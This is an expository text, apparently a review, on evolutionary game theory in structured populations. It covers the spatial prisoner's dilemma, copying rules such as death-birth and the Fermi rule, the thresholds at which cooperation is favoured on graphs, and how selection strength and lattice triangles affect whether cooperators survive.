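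Players could instead rate an action by the average payoff of everyone in view who took it, themselves included. A border defector earned b and its defecting neighbour earned 0, so defection averages b/2. Its cooperating neighbour earned b − 2c, which is more than b/2 if b exceeds 4c. Under the same condition, a border cooperator also finds that cooperation has the higher average. With b = 5 and c = 1, the border defector compares 2.5 for defection with 3 for cooperation and starts to cooperate, although it earned 5 itself. It switches because the average includes the defector behind the border, whom a player looking for the highest earner ignores.

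### What Nowak and May found

Robert Axelrod had already put players on a lattice in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), but his players met repeatedly and could retaliate against defectors. In the 1992 study by Nowak and May, players meet each neighbour once per round and remember nothing. Each square holds one player, who either cooperates or defects with every neighbour until the next update, when all players apply copy-the-best simultaneously. A player's next strategy depends on its neighbours' payoffs, which depend on the neighbours' neighbours, so with eight neighbours it depends on a block of 25 squares.

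In the best-known version, players have eight neighbours and also play against themselves, which adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's. At a straight border, a cooperator earns 6 and a defector earns 3T, so cooperators advance if T is below 2. At the corner of a large square block of defectors, a defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. The highest payoff for a cooperator is 9, so defectors spread from the corners if T is above 9/5. When T is between 9/5 and 2, cooperators therefore advance at straight borders and defectors advance at irregular ones.

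Neither cooperators nor defectors can take over under these conditions. Defectors spread outward at the corners, but this creates new straight edges along which cooperators push them back. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break up. A single initial defector produces a symmetrical pattern that looks like a Persian carpet, while a random initial mixture produces an irregular pattern that never seems to settle. Nowak and Sigmund report that the share of cooperators is about 32% for any T in this range and for many starting patterns.

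The range itself depends on the neighbourhood, as Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, a textbook chapter, shows for versions without self-play.

| Who plays whom | Defectors can spread into cooperation if | Cooperators can push defectors back if | Both happen for T between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four neighbours | 3T > 4 | 2T < 3 | 4/3 and 3/2 |
| Eight neighbours | 5T > 8 | 3T < 5 | 8/5 and 5/3 |
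| Eight neighbours and oneself | 5T > 9 | 3T < 6 | 9/5 and 2 |

With eight neighbours, leaving out the game against oneself reduces the width of the range from 0.2 to about 0.07. Within it, the share of cooperators is still about 30%. A finite lattice has finitely many patterns, so the changes must eventually repeat, but Nowak notes that this could take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

Cooperators survive over a much wider range of T than 8/5 to 5/3, although outside those limits their final number depends strongly on the starting pattern. Nowak shows snapshots of a 100 × 100 lattice with eight neighbours and no self-play. At T = 1.10, most players cooperate, with a few isolated lines of defectors. At T = 1.55, the defectors form an irregular network that no longer changes, but most players are cooperators. At T = 1.70, most players defect, and cooperators survive in a few frozen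 clusters.

The outcome of an invasion also depends on the size of the group. A lone defector always turns its eight neighbours into defectors, forming a block of nine. Below T = 6/5, the block shrinks back to one defector in the next round, and the cycle repeats. Between 6/5 and 7/5, it shrinks to a cross of five and then to one. Between 7/5 and 8/5, it stays at nine, and above 8/5 it grows.

A lone cooperator disappears at once, but a 2 × 2 block of cooperators can grow. Each member earns 3, while an outside defector touches at most two of them and so earns at most 2T. The block therefore grows if T is below 3/2 and vanishes if T is above it. A 3 × 3 block grows in all directions below 3/2, grows only along its sides between 3/2 and 5/3, and then stays unchanged up to 8/3, which is beyond the usual range of T. Between 3/2 and 5/3, a formation of ten cooperators can travel across a lattice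 of defectors without growing. When two of these formations collide, cooperation can spread rapidly.

### Beyond the weak game

In the weak game, two defectors earn nothing from each other (P = 0). Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002) drop this assumption in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*. They keep four neighbours, copy-the-best, R = 3 and S = 0, but vary T and P. They work out who copies whom at a border, then check the results on a 40 × 40 lattice.

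With T = 3.5 and P = 0.5, cooperators soon become the majority, even from a starting block of nine. With T = 3.9 and the same P, the block grows, splits and keeps changing, and on average fewer than half the players cooperate. With T = 4.5 and P = 1, the block grows from nine cooperators to 13 and then stops. If T + P is more than 2R, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns more than a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours, and defectors take over from a random start. Nowak and Sigmund cite the same limit from a 1994 study by Lindgren and Nordahl. The standard payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, lie exactly on this limit.

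For the donation game, the conditions that Schweitzer and colleagues derive reduce to the ratio of b to c.

| Benefit b | Outcome with four neighbours and copy-the-best |
| --- | --- |
| More than 4c | Cooperators hold most of the lattice |
| Between 2c and 4c | Cooperators survive in small clusters |
| Between 4c/3 and 2c | A perfectly straight border holds, but defectors take over from a random start |
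| Less than 4c/3 | Defectors take over from any start |

In the donation game, no ratio of benefit to cost lets cooperators advance along straight borders while defectors invade at corners. With eight neighbours, for example, cooperators advance along a straight border only if b is more than 4c, and corner defectors earn more than the best-paid cooperators only if b is less than 8c/3. The donation game therefore lacks the mechanism behind the ever-changing patterns of the 1992 study, although that mechanism also works in some games with P above 0, such as the one with T = 3.9 and P = 0.5. Cooperators can survive in the donation game without it, but with four neighbours and a random start they need a benefit of more than twice the cost.

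### What if players don't all update at once?

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that individuals in real populations don't all update at the same moment. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations on a 99 × 99 lattice with one defector in the middle. When all players updated together, the simulation produced the same carpet-like pattern. When one random player updated at a time, still using copy-the-best, everyone was defecting within about a hundred rounds. They report the same outcome whenever the simulation started with at least one defector.

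When players update one at a time, cooperators gain no ground along a straight border with defectors. With eight neighbours plus self-play and T = 1.9, border cooperators earn 6 and border defectors 5.7, so one defector, chosen at random, switches to cooperation. The defectors directly above and below it now have four cooperating neighbours instead of three and earn 7.6. They won't switch, because no cooperator they can see earns more than 7. The new cooperator earns only 4, and when its turn comes again, the highest earners in view are these two defectors, so it goes back to defecting. Meanwhile, defectors at the corners of a block of defectors still earn 9.5, more than any cooperator, and keep spreading. If all border defectors switch in the same round, as in Nowak and May's version, the whole border advances, which makes up for the losses at the corners.

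Below T = 9/5, defectors at the corners earn less than the best-paid cooperators. Without self-play, the limit is 8/5. Nowak gives an example just below it, at T = 1.59, in which a 3 × 3 block of cooperators spreads into a lattice of defectors even though players update one at a time and the border becomes ragged.

Huberman and Glance also tested an intermediate case where players update one at a time but act on old scores. Longer delays led to more cooperation in the end. This fits the border example, because border defectors who act on old scores still switch to cooperating after a neighbour's switch has raised their own earnings.

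Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May answered in 1994 with models that add chance to the copying as well as to the timing. Nowak and Sigmund summarise the results. The models raise every score in a square's neighbourhood to the power m, then give the square to a cooperator with a probability equal to the cooperators' share of the total. The exponent m sets the strength of selection. At m = 0, scores do not matter. At m = 1, a player who scored 6 is 5% more likely to be copied than one who scored 5.7. At m = 10 the advantage is 67%, and at m = 100 the higher scorer is about 170 times as likely to be copied. As m grows without limit, the rule becomes copy-the-best.

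Simulations with T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, between 1 and 2 compared updating all players together with updating them one at a time. When players copy their best-scoring neighbour, Huberman and Glance were right that at high T cooperators survive only if everyone updates together. At lower T, over a substantial part of the range, cooperators survive with either timing. When the chance of being copied is proportional to score (m = 1), cooperators survive for more values of T if players update one at a time, so the effect of timing can be reversed. But the range at m = 1 is small with either timing, because cooperators in the middle of a cluster score well but have no defecting neighbours to copy them, and those at the edge don't score high enough for proportional copying to favour them.

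As on the ring of 20 players, cooperators in these simulations sometimes die out even though their average payoff is always higher than the defectors'. They can die out even when a lone cooperator is copied more than once on average. If larger clusters fail to grow, a run of bad luck can eliminate all the cooperators.

Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, report that when Mukherji and co-authors added random elements to the model, cooperation disappeared for T between 9/5 and 2. They explain that cooperators in this range depend on straight borders, and random copying doesn't leave any borders straight. Their own version keeps the same neighbourhood, but players update one at a time using the Fermi rule. In that version, cooperators disappear before T reaches 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried.

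EvoLudo, a site with simulations of evolutionary games, shows the same process close to the point where cooperators die out. A broad straight stripe of cooperators begins to expand into the defectors' territory. Because the players don't all move at the same time, the edge becomes uneven and defectors get in. Small compact clusters of cooperators break off and wander through the defectors.

At low T, chance can help cooperators instead. Under copy-the-best, small groups of defectors in a cooperating population stay in place forever or grow and shrink in a fixed cycle. Szabó and Tőke find that with random copying these groups move around, merge when they meet and sometimes vanish. For T slightly above 1, they all eventually disappear, leaving only cooperators. Under copy-the-best, a lattice with a single defector could never reach that state.

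Nowak and Sigmund also describe simulations in which a square may stay empty when the players around it earn little. This helps cooperators far more than the timing of updates hurts them, because defectors' neighbourhoods empty out and cooperators can move in. Cooperators then survive even at m = 1 and at very high T.

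## Why does the exact copying rule matter so much when selection is weak?

In a well-mixed population, weak selection makes the usual pairwise rules almost interchangeable, and none of them favours cooperation. On a network, the choice of rule can determine whether selection favours cooperation. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, the death-birth rule favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough, but the Fermi rule does not, however large the benefit.

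### Clusters form without any selection

Suppose payoffs don't matter (β = 0), everyone has k neighbours, and a share x of the players cooperates. Cooperators still end up next to other cooperators. Right after a player copies a neighbour, the two have the same strategy, and they stay alike until one of them copies somebody else. When one of two neighbours updates, it copies the other with probability 1/k, which makes them alike. Otherwise it copies one of its other neighbours, which may make them different. Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, show that these effects balance when a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability

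((k − 2)x + 1)/(k − 1).

A defector's neighbour cooperates with probability (k − 2)x/(k − 1). With four neighbours each and 10% cooperators, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates 40% of the time, and a defector's neighbour less than 7% of the time. As a result, 12% of links join a cooperator to a defector, compared with 18% in a random mixture.

The formula assumes that every player has more than two neighbours and that the network is very large, with no short loops such as triangles. Large random networks in which everyone has k neighbours come close to meeting these assumptions. The square lattice has many loops of four players, so the formula is only an approximation there.

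Weak selection hardly disturbs this pattern. The clusters settle at a speed that doesn't depend on β, while the overall share of cooperators changes at a rate proportional to β, so the clustering has time to adjust as that share changes. Ohtsuki and Nowak find the same clustering under the death-birth rule, the imitation rule with own payoff and the Fermi rule, so the amount of clustering can't explain why these rules give different results.

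### Who competes with whom

The two probabilities above differ by 1/(k − 1), so if we set aside one neighbour of each player, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among the remaining k − 1 than a defector does. Ohtsuki and colleagues use this to explain the results for the donation game.

Under the death-birth rule, the updating player's neighbours compete to be copied. The updating player gives the same to each of them, so any difference in what they receive comes from their other neighbours. If each player has k = 4 neighbours and 10% of players cooperate, a competing cooperator has on average 1.2 cooperators among its other three neighbours, while a competing defector has 0.2. The cooperator therefore receives b more than the defector on average, but it pays 4c to help its four neighbours. It earns more if b > 4c, or in general if b/c > k.

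Under the Fermi rule, the two competitors are neighbours, so a cooperator helps its own rivals. The cooperator again has 1.2 cooperators among its other three neighbours, but its fourth neighbour is the defector, which gives it nothing. The defector has 0.2 cooperators among its other three neighbours, and its fourth is the cooperator, so it also has 1.2. Both receive the same help, and the cooperator is 4c behind whatever the value of b.

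Clustering still slows the spread of defectors because it separates them from cooperators. With four neighbours, links between cooperators and defectors are a third less common than in a random mixture. For the same averaged payoffs and the same β, the share of cooperators therefore falls two-thirds as fast as in a well-mixed population.

Under the imitation rule with own payoff, a player reconsidering its strategy compares its neighbours' payoffs with each other and with its own. Cooperation is then favoured if b/c > k + 2, so with four neighbours the benefit has to exceed six times the cost instead of four times.

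Ohtsuki and colleagues noted that b/c > k resembles Hamilton's rule from biology, under which helping a relative can spread if b/c > 1/r, where r measures how closely the two are related. Having few neighbours has a similar effect to being closely related. The researchers also suggested an experiment in which people play on fixed networks, and predicted that fewer connections would lead to more cooperation.

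The threshold depends on what counts as success. In a 1998 model by van Baalen and Rand, some places on the network can be empty, and the benefit must exceed k²/(k − 1) times the cost for a few cooperators to start increasing. With four neighbours, that multiple is 5.3 instead of 4. The threshold of 4 comes from a test that covers the whole process, from one cooperator to a population without defectors.

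Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, compare four rules in which one player's strategy replaces a neighbour's. Two of the rules can favour cooperation. In these, chance picks the first player from the whole population, and payoffs then decide which neighbour that player copies or replaces. The other two never favour cooperation, because payoffs decide who is picked from the whole population and chance picks the neighbour. One of these is birth-death updating, in which players with high fitness are more likely to pass their strategy to a random neighbour. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that birth-death updating is equivalent to the Fermi rule under weak selection.

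### The replicator equation on graphs

The donation game is only one kind of prisoner's dilemma. For other payoffs, Ohtsuki and Nowak derive a version of the replicator equation for networks in which everyone has k neighbours, with k above 2. With two strategies, the share of cooperators changes in proportion to

x(1 − x) × [x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P) + H].

Without H, this is the usual replicator equation. H is the effect of the network, and it depends on the copying rule.

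| Copying rule | H |
| --- | --- |
| Fermi rule | [(R − P) − (T − S)] / (k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)(R − P) − (T − S)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation with own payoff | [(k + 3)(R − P) − 3(T − S)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

R − P is how much better cooperators do among themselves than defectors do among themselves, and it matters because clustered players often meet their own kind. T − S is how much more a defector gets than the cooperator it is playing against. It matters because a player who competes with its neighbours gains by leaving them worse off, which Ohtsuki and Nowak call spite. The two differences count equally under the Fermi rule, but under death-birth R − P counts k + 1 times as much as T − S.

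In every prisoner's dilemma, T − S is larger than R − P, so H is negative under the Fermi rule. The other two terms in the brackets are also negative, so the share of defectors grows at every value of x. The same result holds for the weak prisoner's dilemma. As k grows, H shrinks towards zero under all three rules, and the equation approaches the one for a well-mixed population.

In the donation game, the terms in the brackets add up to H − c, which doesn't depend on x. So either cooperators increase at every share or defectors do, and the two cannot coexist. With four neighbours and death-birth updating, H is (4b − 6c)/10, which is more than c if b is more than 4c.

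With other payoffs, the two strategies can coexist, or the outcome can depend on the starting mix. Suppose each individual has three neighbours and updating is death-birth. With T = 8, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the brackets come to 1 − 2x, so the population moves towards half cooperators from either side. With T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, they come to x − 1/2, so whichever strategy starts with a majority takes over. In a well-mixed population, defectors would win in both games.

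In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.7 and four neighbours, the equation predicts 47% cooperators under death-birth, 19% under the imitation rule with own payoff, and none under the Fermi rule. But the equation describes the limit of very weak selection, and on lattices with stronger selection, cooperators survive under the Fermi rule if T is only a little above 1, as in the simulations by Szabó and Tőke.

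### Tracing strategies back to their source

The results so far rest on an approximation for infinite networks without short loops. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) find the exact condition under weak selection for any network by tracing strategies backwards in time.

Under pure copying, each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of their own neighbours, and so on. Traced backwards, this chain is a random walk on the network. If you trace the chains of two players back, one step at a time, they eventually reach the same player and share one history from there. The average number of steps this takes is the *coalescence time* of the two players. Allen and colleagues prove that if pure copying starts with one randomly placed cooperator and runs until one strategy is left, the coalescence time of two players is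 also the average number of updates during which their strategies differ. Two players with a short coalescence time therefore have the same strategy for most of the process.

Let τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ be the average coalescence times between the players at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps, respectively. If everyone has k equally strong links, a short calculation gives these times.

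- In the long run, two independent walkers stand on the same player 1/N of the time, so on average N steps pass from one meeting to the next. The first of these steps takes them apart to neighbouring players, which leaves τ₁ = N − 1.
- A walk of two steps is a walk of one step plus another step. Neighbours are always different players, and when two walkers stand on different players, moving one of them reduces the average time to the meeting by 1. So τ₂ = N − 2.
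- A walk of two steps ends where it began with probability 1/k. In that case the remaining time is 0, and the third step raises it to N − 1. Otherwise the third step reduces it by 1. On average, τ₃ = N + N/k − 3.

With 100 players and four neighbours each, the times are 99, 98 and 122.

Under death-birth, a cooperator competes with players two steps away, because they share a neighbour whom both might replace. Let M be the average number of updates until only one strategy is left. The cooperator pays c throughout and receives b from a neighbour whenever that neighbour also cooperates, which is for M − τ₁ updates. Its rival pays c for M − τ₂ updates. The rival's neighbours are three steps away from the original cooperator, so the rival receives b for M − τ₃ updates. The cooperator does better if

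−cM + b(M − τ₁) > −c(M − τ₂) + b(M − τ₃).

M cancels, and the condition becomes b(τ₃ − τ₁) > cτ₂. With the values above, this is b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2), or

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

For a large population, this is b/c > k. In small populations the threshold is higher. With ten neighbours, it is 12.25 for 100 players and 10.4 for 500. If everyone is linked to half the population or more, no benefit is large enough. This matches earlier simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, in which b/c > k seemed necessary but not quite sufficient, especially with many neighbours and few players.

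Under the Fermi rule, the rival is one step away. It loses c for M − τ₁ updates and receives b for M − τ₂ updates, so the condition is b(τ₂ − τ₁) > cτ₁. Since τ₂ = τ₁ − 1 and τ₁ = N − 1, this becomes −b > c(N − 1). No positive b satisfies this, but a sufficiently negative b does, so the rule could favour players who accept a loss of c to harm each neighbour by more than (N − 1)c.

On a network where everyone has k equal links, the thresholds in the donation game depend only on N and k, not on whether a player's neighbours are also linked to each other.

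*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that under weak selection the birth-death rule never favours cooperation from any arrangement of cooperators and defectors, so starting with a cluster of cooperators doesn't help either.

The strength of the links does matter. The 1/k in τ₃ is the chance that a walk returns to its start after two steps, which is also the chance that a neighbour you pick would pick you back. Allen and colleagues find that cooperation does best when this chance is high. Suppose everyone in a large population has five neighbours, and one of each person's links is ten times as strong as each of the other four, so that the two partners play and copy each other ten times as often. The chance of being picked back is then 53%, and the benefit has to exceed only 1.9 times the cost instead of 5 times.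 As the strong link gets stronger, the threshold approaches 1, where any cooperation whose benefit exceeds its cost is favoured.

### Rules in between

For large populations, dividing both conditions by N gives a cooperator's advantage over each kind of competitor, which is b/k − c against a player two steps away and −c against a neighbour. If a share p of the competition is with players two steps away and the rest is with neighbours, the average advantage is pb/k − c, so selection favours cooperation if b/c > k/p.

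Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, object that real populations don't follow a fixed order of births and deaths, and that this detail shouldn't decide whether structure helps cooperation. They therefore mix death-birth and birth-death updates. The threshold is 2k when half the updates are death-birth, and 10k when one in ten is. A small share of death-birth updates is thus enough to make cooperation possible in a large population, but the benefit has to be very large.

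*Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* connects the copying rules in a similar way. A player looks at s of its k neighbours, chosen at random, and gives its own payoff a weight θ between 0 and 1. The observed neighbours share the remaining weight equally. The player then copies one of them, or keeps its own strategy, with probabilities proportional to weight times fitness.

- With s = k and θ = 0, this is the death-birth rule.
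- With s = k and θ = 1/(k + 1), it is the imitation rule with own payoff.
- With s = 1 and θ = 1/2, it is the Fermi rule.

For any s and θ, competition with neighbours has weight 2θs/k, and competition with players two steps away has weight (1 − θ)(s − 1)/(k − 1). The factor of 2 arises because a cooperator competes with a neighbour both when the cooperator reconsiders and might drop its strategy, and when the neighbour reconsiders and might adopt it. Under the imitation rule with own payoff, the weights are in the ratio 2 to k, so p is k/(k + 2) and the threshold is k + 2.

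The thresholds below are for 100 players with six neighbours each. In the last column, a player gives its own payoff the same weight as the payoff of each neighbour it observes.

| Neighbours observed | b/c needed if players ignore their own payoff | b/c needed if their own payoff counts equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | payoffs have no effect | never favoured |
| 2 | 6.7 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
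| 4 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 9.1 |

If players ignore their own payoff, all the competition is between neighbours of the same player, so the threshold is the same whether they observe two neighbours or six. But selection for or against cooperation is only 60% as strong with two observed neighbours as with six, because players see less of the difference in payoffs.

If players also consider their own payoff, observing more neighbours helps cooperation. A player who sees only one neighbour can compare that neighbour only with itself, and cooperators always lose this comparison. A player who sees more neighbours can also compare them with each other, and cooperators can win those comparisons.

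Cooperation becomes harder when players give more weight to their own payoff. If players observe all six neighbours but give their own payoff as much weight as all the neighbours' payoffs together, cooperation requires a benefit more than 23 times the cost. If the weight on their own payoff exceeds about 0.88, no benefit is large enough. The paper compares this attachment to one's current strategy to status quo bias, people's tendency to stick with what they are already doing. The attachment may still be sensible for the individual.

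Players may also differ in how many neighbours they observe. The same paper tests this with 100 players who have five neighbours each and observe three on average. If players ignore their own payoff, it doesn't matter whether they all observe three or some observe one and others five. If they consider it, such differences raise the threshold. As in the table, observing two neighbours instead of three hurts cooperation more than observing four instead of three helps it.

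### When players meet in groups

The same paper also looks at a public goods game. Each player runs a group of itself and its k neighbours, so it also belongs to its neighbours' groups. A cooperator contributes c to each group. The group's total is multiplied by r and shared equally among all k + 1 members, whether or not they contributed. As long as r is below k + 1, a cooperator gets back less than c from its own contribution to each group.

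A player's payoff now also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, because they sit in the same groups. This makes the clustering coefficient matter, which measures how often two neighbours of the same player are also neighbours of each other. The paper finds that when clustering is below a certain level, the ranking of the rules reverses, so that more weight on one's own payoff helps cooperation. For 100 players with 15 neighbours each, its formula gives these values of r, above which selection favours cooperation.

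| Copying rule | No clustering | Clustering coefficient 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death-birth | 19.5 | 12.6 |
| Imitation with own payoff | 19.4 | 13.1 |
| Fermi rule | 18.9 | 18.9 |

The reversal is small and occurs only under narrow conditions. The groups here have 16 members, so at r = 18.9 a contributor gets back more than it puts in. Whenever the ranking is reversed, all the thresholds are above the group size, so the players no longer face a dilemma. They can still fail to contribute because, in a small population, a contribution also raises rivals' payoffs.

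The reversal also needs a dense network. It can happen only if k² + k + 2 is more than 2N, which for 100 players means at least 14 neighbours each. In a large population where everyone has a few neighbours, the usual order holds. With six neighbours and no clustering, r has to exceed about 5.4 under death-birth and 7, the group size, under the Fermi rule. As in the donation game, the Fermi rule favours cooperation only where cooperating is already in a player's own interest.

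The review by Wang and colleagues uses this game to show where the approximation for networks without loops falls short. The approximation tracks only pairs of neighbours, so its results leave out the clustering coefficient, which the exact method based on coalescence times includes.

In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) extend the approximation to group games with any number of strategies and find the same difference between the rules. Under the Fermi rule, a strategy grows if its players earn more than their neighbours, whereas under death-birth it grows if they earn more than players two steps away. They apply this to games in which some players contribute but leave the punishing of defectors to others. These players avoid the payoff loss from punishing, and in a well-mixed population they undermine punishment. Wang, Perc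 and Szolnoki calculate how strong punishment has to be on a network to either eliminate defectors or lead to a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Their results for very weak selection broadly agree with earlier simulations at higher selection strengths.

In these models, people copy along links between two players, but newer work also lets them copy through groups. It uses hypergraphs, networks where a link can join more than two players. *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (2024) splits copying into two choices, first of a group and then of a member of that group. Either choice may or may not depend on fitness, and the paper compares five such rules for public goods games. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) studies populations in which everyone belongs to the same number of equally large groups. It generalises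 b/c > k to this case and calculates thresholds for games in which the payoff doesn't rise in proportion to the number of contributors. Such games can't be broken down into games between pairs.

Lin, Zhou and Fang (2026) note in *Structure-aware imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* that most studies of such networks have looked at the effect of the structure, and that the effect of the copying rule is still poorly understood.

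### How much "favoured" means

Even well above the threshold, weak selection adds little to a lone cooperator's chances. For death-birth with averaged payoffs and fitness equal to 1 + β × payoff, Allen and colleagues calculate that one cooperator takes over with probability

1/N + (β/2N) × [b(τ₃ − τ₁) − cτ₂],

as long as selection is weak. Take 100 players with four neighbours each, c = 1 and β = 0.01. The threshold for b is 4.3. At b = 5, the cooperator's chance is 1.085%, compared with 1% by pure luck. At b = 6, the chance is 1.2%, and a single defector among cooperators has a chance of 0.8%. If mutation is rare and equally common in both directions, the population would spend about 60% of its time in full cooperation. This is better than the 50% that pure luck would give, but far from stable cooperation.

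Like the weak-selection formulas for well-mixed populations, this one holds only when β is small compared with 1/N. For b = 6, c = 1 and four neighbours in a population of 10,000, β would have to be below 0.00004 to keep the added term under a tenth of 1/N. The replicator equation on graphs requires only that β be small, not that it be small compared with 1/N. In a large population, we can therefore still use it to predict which strategy becomes more common when the formula for the chance of taking over no longer applies.

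Allen and colleagues tested their threshold with simulations on four kinds of random networks of 100 players, at β = 0.025 and c = 1. At these values, cooperation reduces fitness by 2.5%, as researchers measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The predicted thresholds were still accurate. Players in these networks had unequal numbers of neighbours, and in such networks the threshold can be quite different from the average number of neighbours.

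No comparable formula exists for stronger selection. Allen and colleagues point to a proof that no efficient general method can exist unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* notes that much of the theoretical work on cooperation assumes weak selection.

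Even the weak-selection calculations become computationally demanding for large networks, because they need a coalescence time for every pair of players. According to Wang, Li and Szolnoki's review, a laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 players, and the largest published calculation covers about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 players at any selection strength.

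## Is there a selection strength at which cooperation does best?

When selection is very weak, the Fermi rule never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. When selection is as strong as possible and players copy the best earner in their neighbourhood, clusters of cooperators can survive on a lattice. Many lattice simulations use selection strengths between these extremes. Players add up their payoffs and update one at a time with the Fermi rule, at a moderate noise K (the inverse of β). Whether cooperation does best at an intermediate K depends on the network.

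### How cooperators die out

Szabó and Tőke let players on a square lattice play the weak prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours and with themselves. At K = 0.5, everyone ends up cooperating if T is below 1.269 and defecting if T is above 1.664, with cooperators and defectors coexisting in between. At K = 0.1, cooperators survive up to T = 1.847, but their share drops in steps as T rises towards that limit. One drop is near T = 4/3, where a defector with three cooperating neighbours begins to earn more than a cooperator with three. The other is near T = 3/2, where the same happens for players with two cooperating neighbours.

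Just below the upper threshold, the few remaining cooperators live in small colonies scattered among the defectors. The colonies wander, merge, split, or vanish. Cooperation lasts if colonies split often enough to replace those that vanish. An infection that spreads by contact behaves the same way, and physicists call this kind of transition directed percolation.

The share of cooperators falls smoothly to zero at such a threshold. Close to it, the share is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.58, at any K and for many different rules. Halving the distance therefore cuts the share by about a third. Near the threshold, colonies of cooperators are rare and change slowly, so a small lattice can lose its last cooperators by chance where a large one would keep them. Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*,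 needed more than a million players and more than a million rounds to locate such thresholds accurately.

### The square lattice without self-play

Most later studies leave out the game each player plays against itself. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki left it out in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* and measured the highest T at which cooperators survive for many values of K. On the square lattice this threshold peaks at only about 1.08, near K = 0.32, and falls towards 1 as K goes to zero or to infinity. According to Szabó and Fáth, cooperators at K = 0.1 are already close to extinction at T = 1.036, compared with 1.847 when players also play themselves.

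With T fixed at 1.05, cooperators die out when K is close to zero, survive at intermediate values of K, and die out again at higher ones. A two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors shows why some noise helps. Each cooperator earns 2, and each defector beside the block has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.05. Suppose one of these defectors copies the cooperator next to it. A defector that touches both the new cooperator and the block now has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2.1, while the block member next to it still earns 2.

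Without noise, the block member copies this defector whenever it compares payoffs with it, and the defector never copies the block member. The defector's lead is only 0.1, but any lead is enough. The same thing happens at every T above 1, because 2T is then more than 2. With some noise, the small lead matters much less.

| Comparison (T = 1.05) | K = 0.01 | K = 0.3 | K = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
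| Defector earning 1.05 copies a cooperator earning 2 | almost 100% | 96% | 58% |
| Defector earning 2.1 copies a cooperator earning 2 | 0.005% | 42% | 49% |

When T is only slightly above 1, a defector's lead over a cooperator with equally many cooperating neighbours is small, while a cooperator with one more cooperating neighbour than the defector usually leads by nearly 1. At K = 0.3, the small leads have little effect on who copies whom, but the large ones still have a strong effect. At K = 3, neither has much effect. This probably explains much of the peak, although the exact position of the threshold comes from simulations.

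It also explains why the peak disappears when players also play against themselves. The block member would then earn 3, more than the defector's 2.1, so noise could only make the cooperator less likely to win the comparison. Hauert and Szabó note that in models with self-play, no noise level above zero is best for cooperation.

### Why triangles matter

The Kagome lattice also gives everyone four neighbours, but it consists of triangles that touch at their corners, so each player belongs to two triangles. Szabó and colleagues found no peak on this lattice. Cooperators survive up to T = 3/2 without noise, and this threshold only falls as noise rises.

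Suppose three cooperators form a triangle among defectors, so that each earns 2. One of them, Anna, also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, who earn T each. When one of these defectors copies her, Anna has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the other defector has two and earns 2T. That defector can also copy Anna, and without noise it does so if 2T < 3. The second triangle then contains only cooperators, each with at least two cooperating neighbours, and cooperation can spread to the next triangle in the same way. The condition 2T < 3 gives exactly the limit of T = 3/2 found in the simulations.

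On the square lattice, the defector who earns 2T has two cooperating neighbours, a block member who earns 2 and the new cooperator, who earns 1. That defector is not next to the cooperator whose earnings rise to 3. In the triangle, the defector who gains most from the new cooperator is next to the cooperator who gains most.

Triangles alone aren't enough, however. Szabó and colleagues also tried a lattice built from groups of four players, in which each player neighbours the other three members of their group and one player outside it. Its clustering coefficient, the usual measure of how common triangles are, is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the Kagome lattice. Yet its threshold is almost the same as on the square lattice at every K, because triangles in different groups share no players. They therefore conjecture that without noise, cooperators survive only if overlapping triangles link up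 across the whole network.

| Network | Neighbours | Triangles | Cooperators as noise vanishes (T above 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeycomb lattice | 3 | none | die out |
| Square lattice | 4 | none | die out |
| Linked groups of four | 4 | only within groups | die out |
| Cubic lattice | 6 | none | die out |
| Kagome lattice | 4 | linked throughout | survive up to T = 3/2 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | linked throughout | survive |
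| Square lattice with diagonals | 8 | linked throughout | survive |

There are exceptions. In a large group where everyone neighbours everyone else, every three players form a triangle, but the group behaves like a well-mixed population and defectors win. On a ring where players also neighbour the players two places away, the triangles are linked, but cooperators and defectors do not coexist. At a given K, the ring switches abruptly from full cooperation to full defection as T rises.

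### Where the pair approximation fails

The pair approximation, the usual shortcut for calculating such thresholds, tracks only how often neighbours have the same or different strategies. On the square lattice, its threshold rises towards T = 2 as noise approaches zero, but simulations give a threshold of 1 in that limit.

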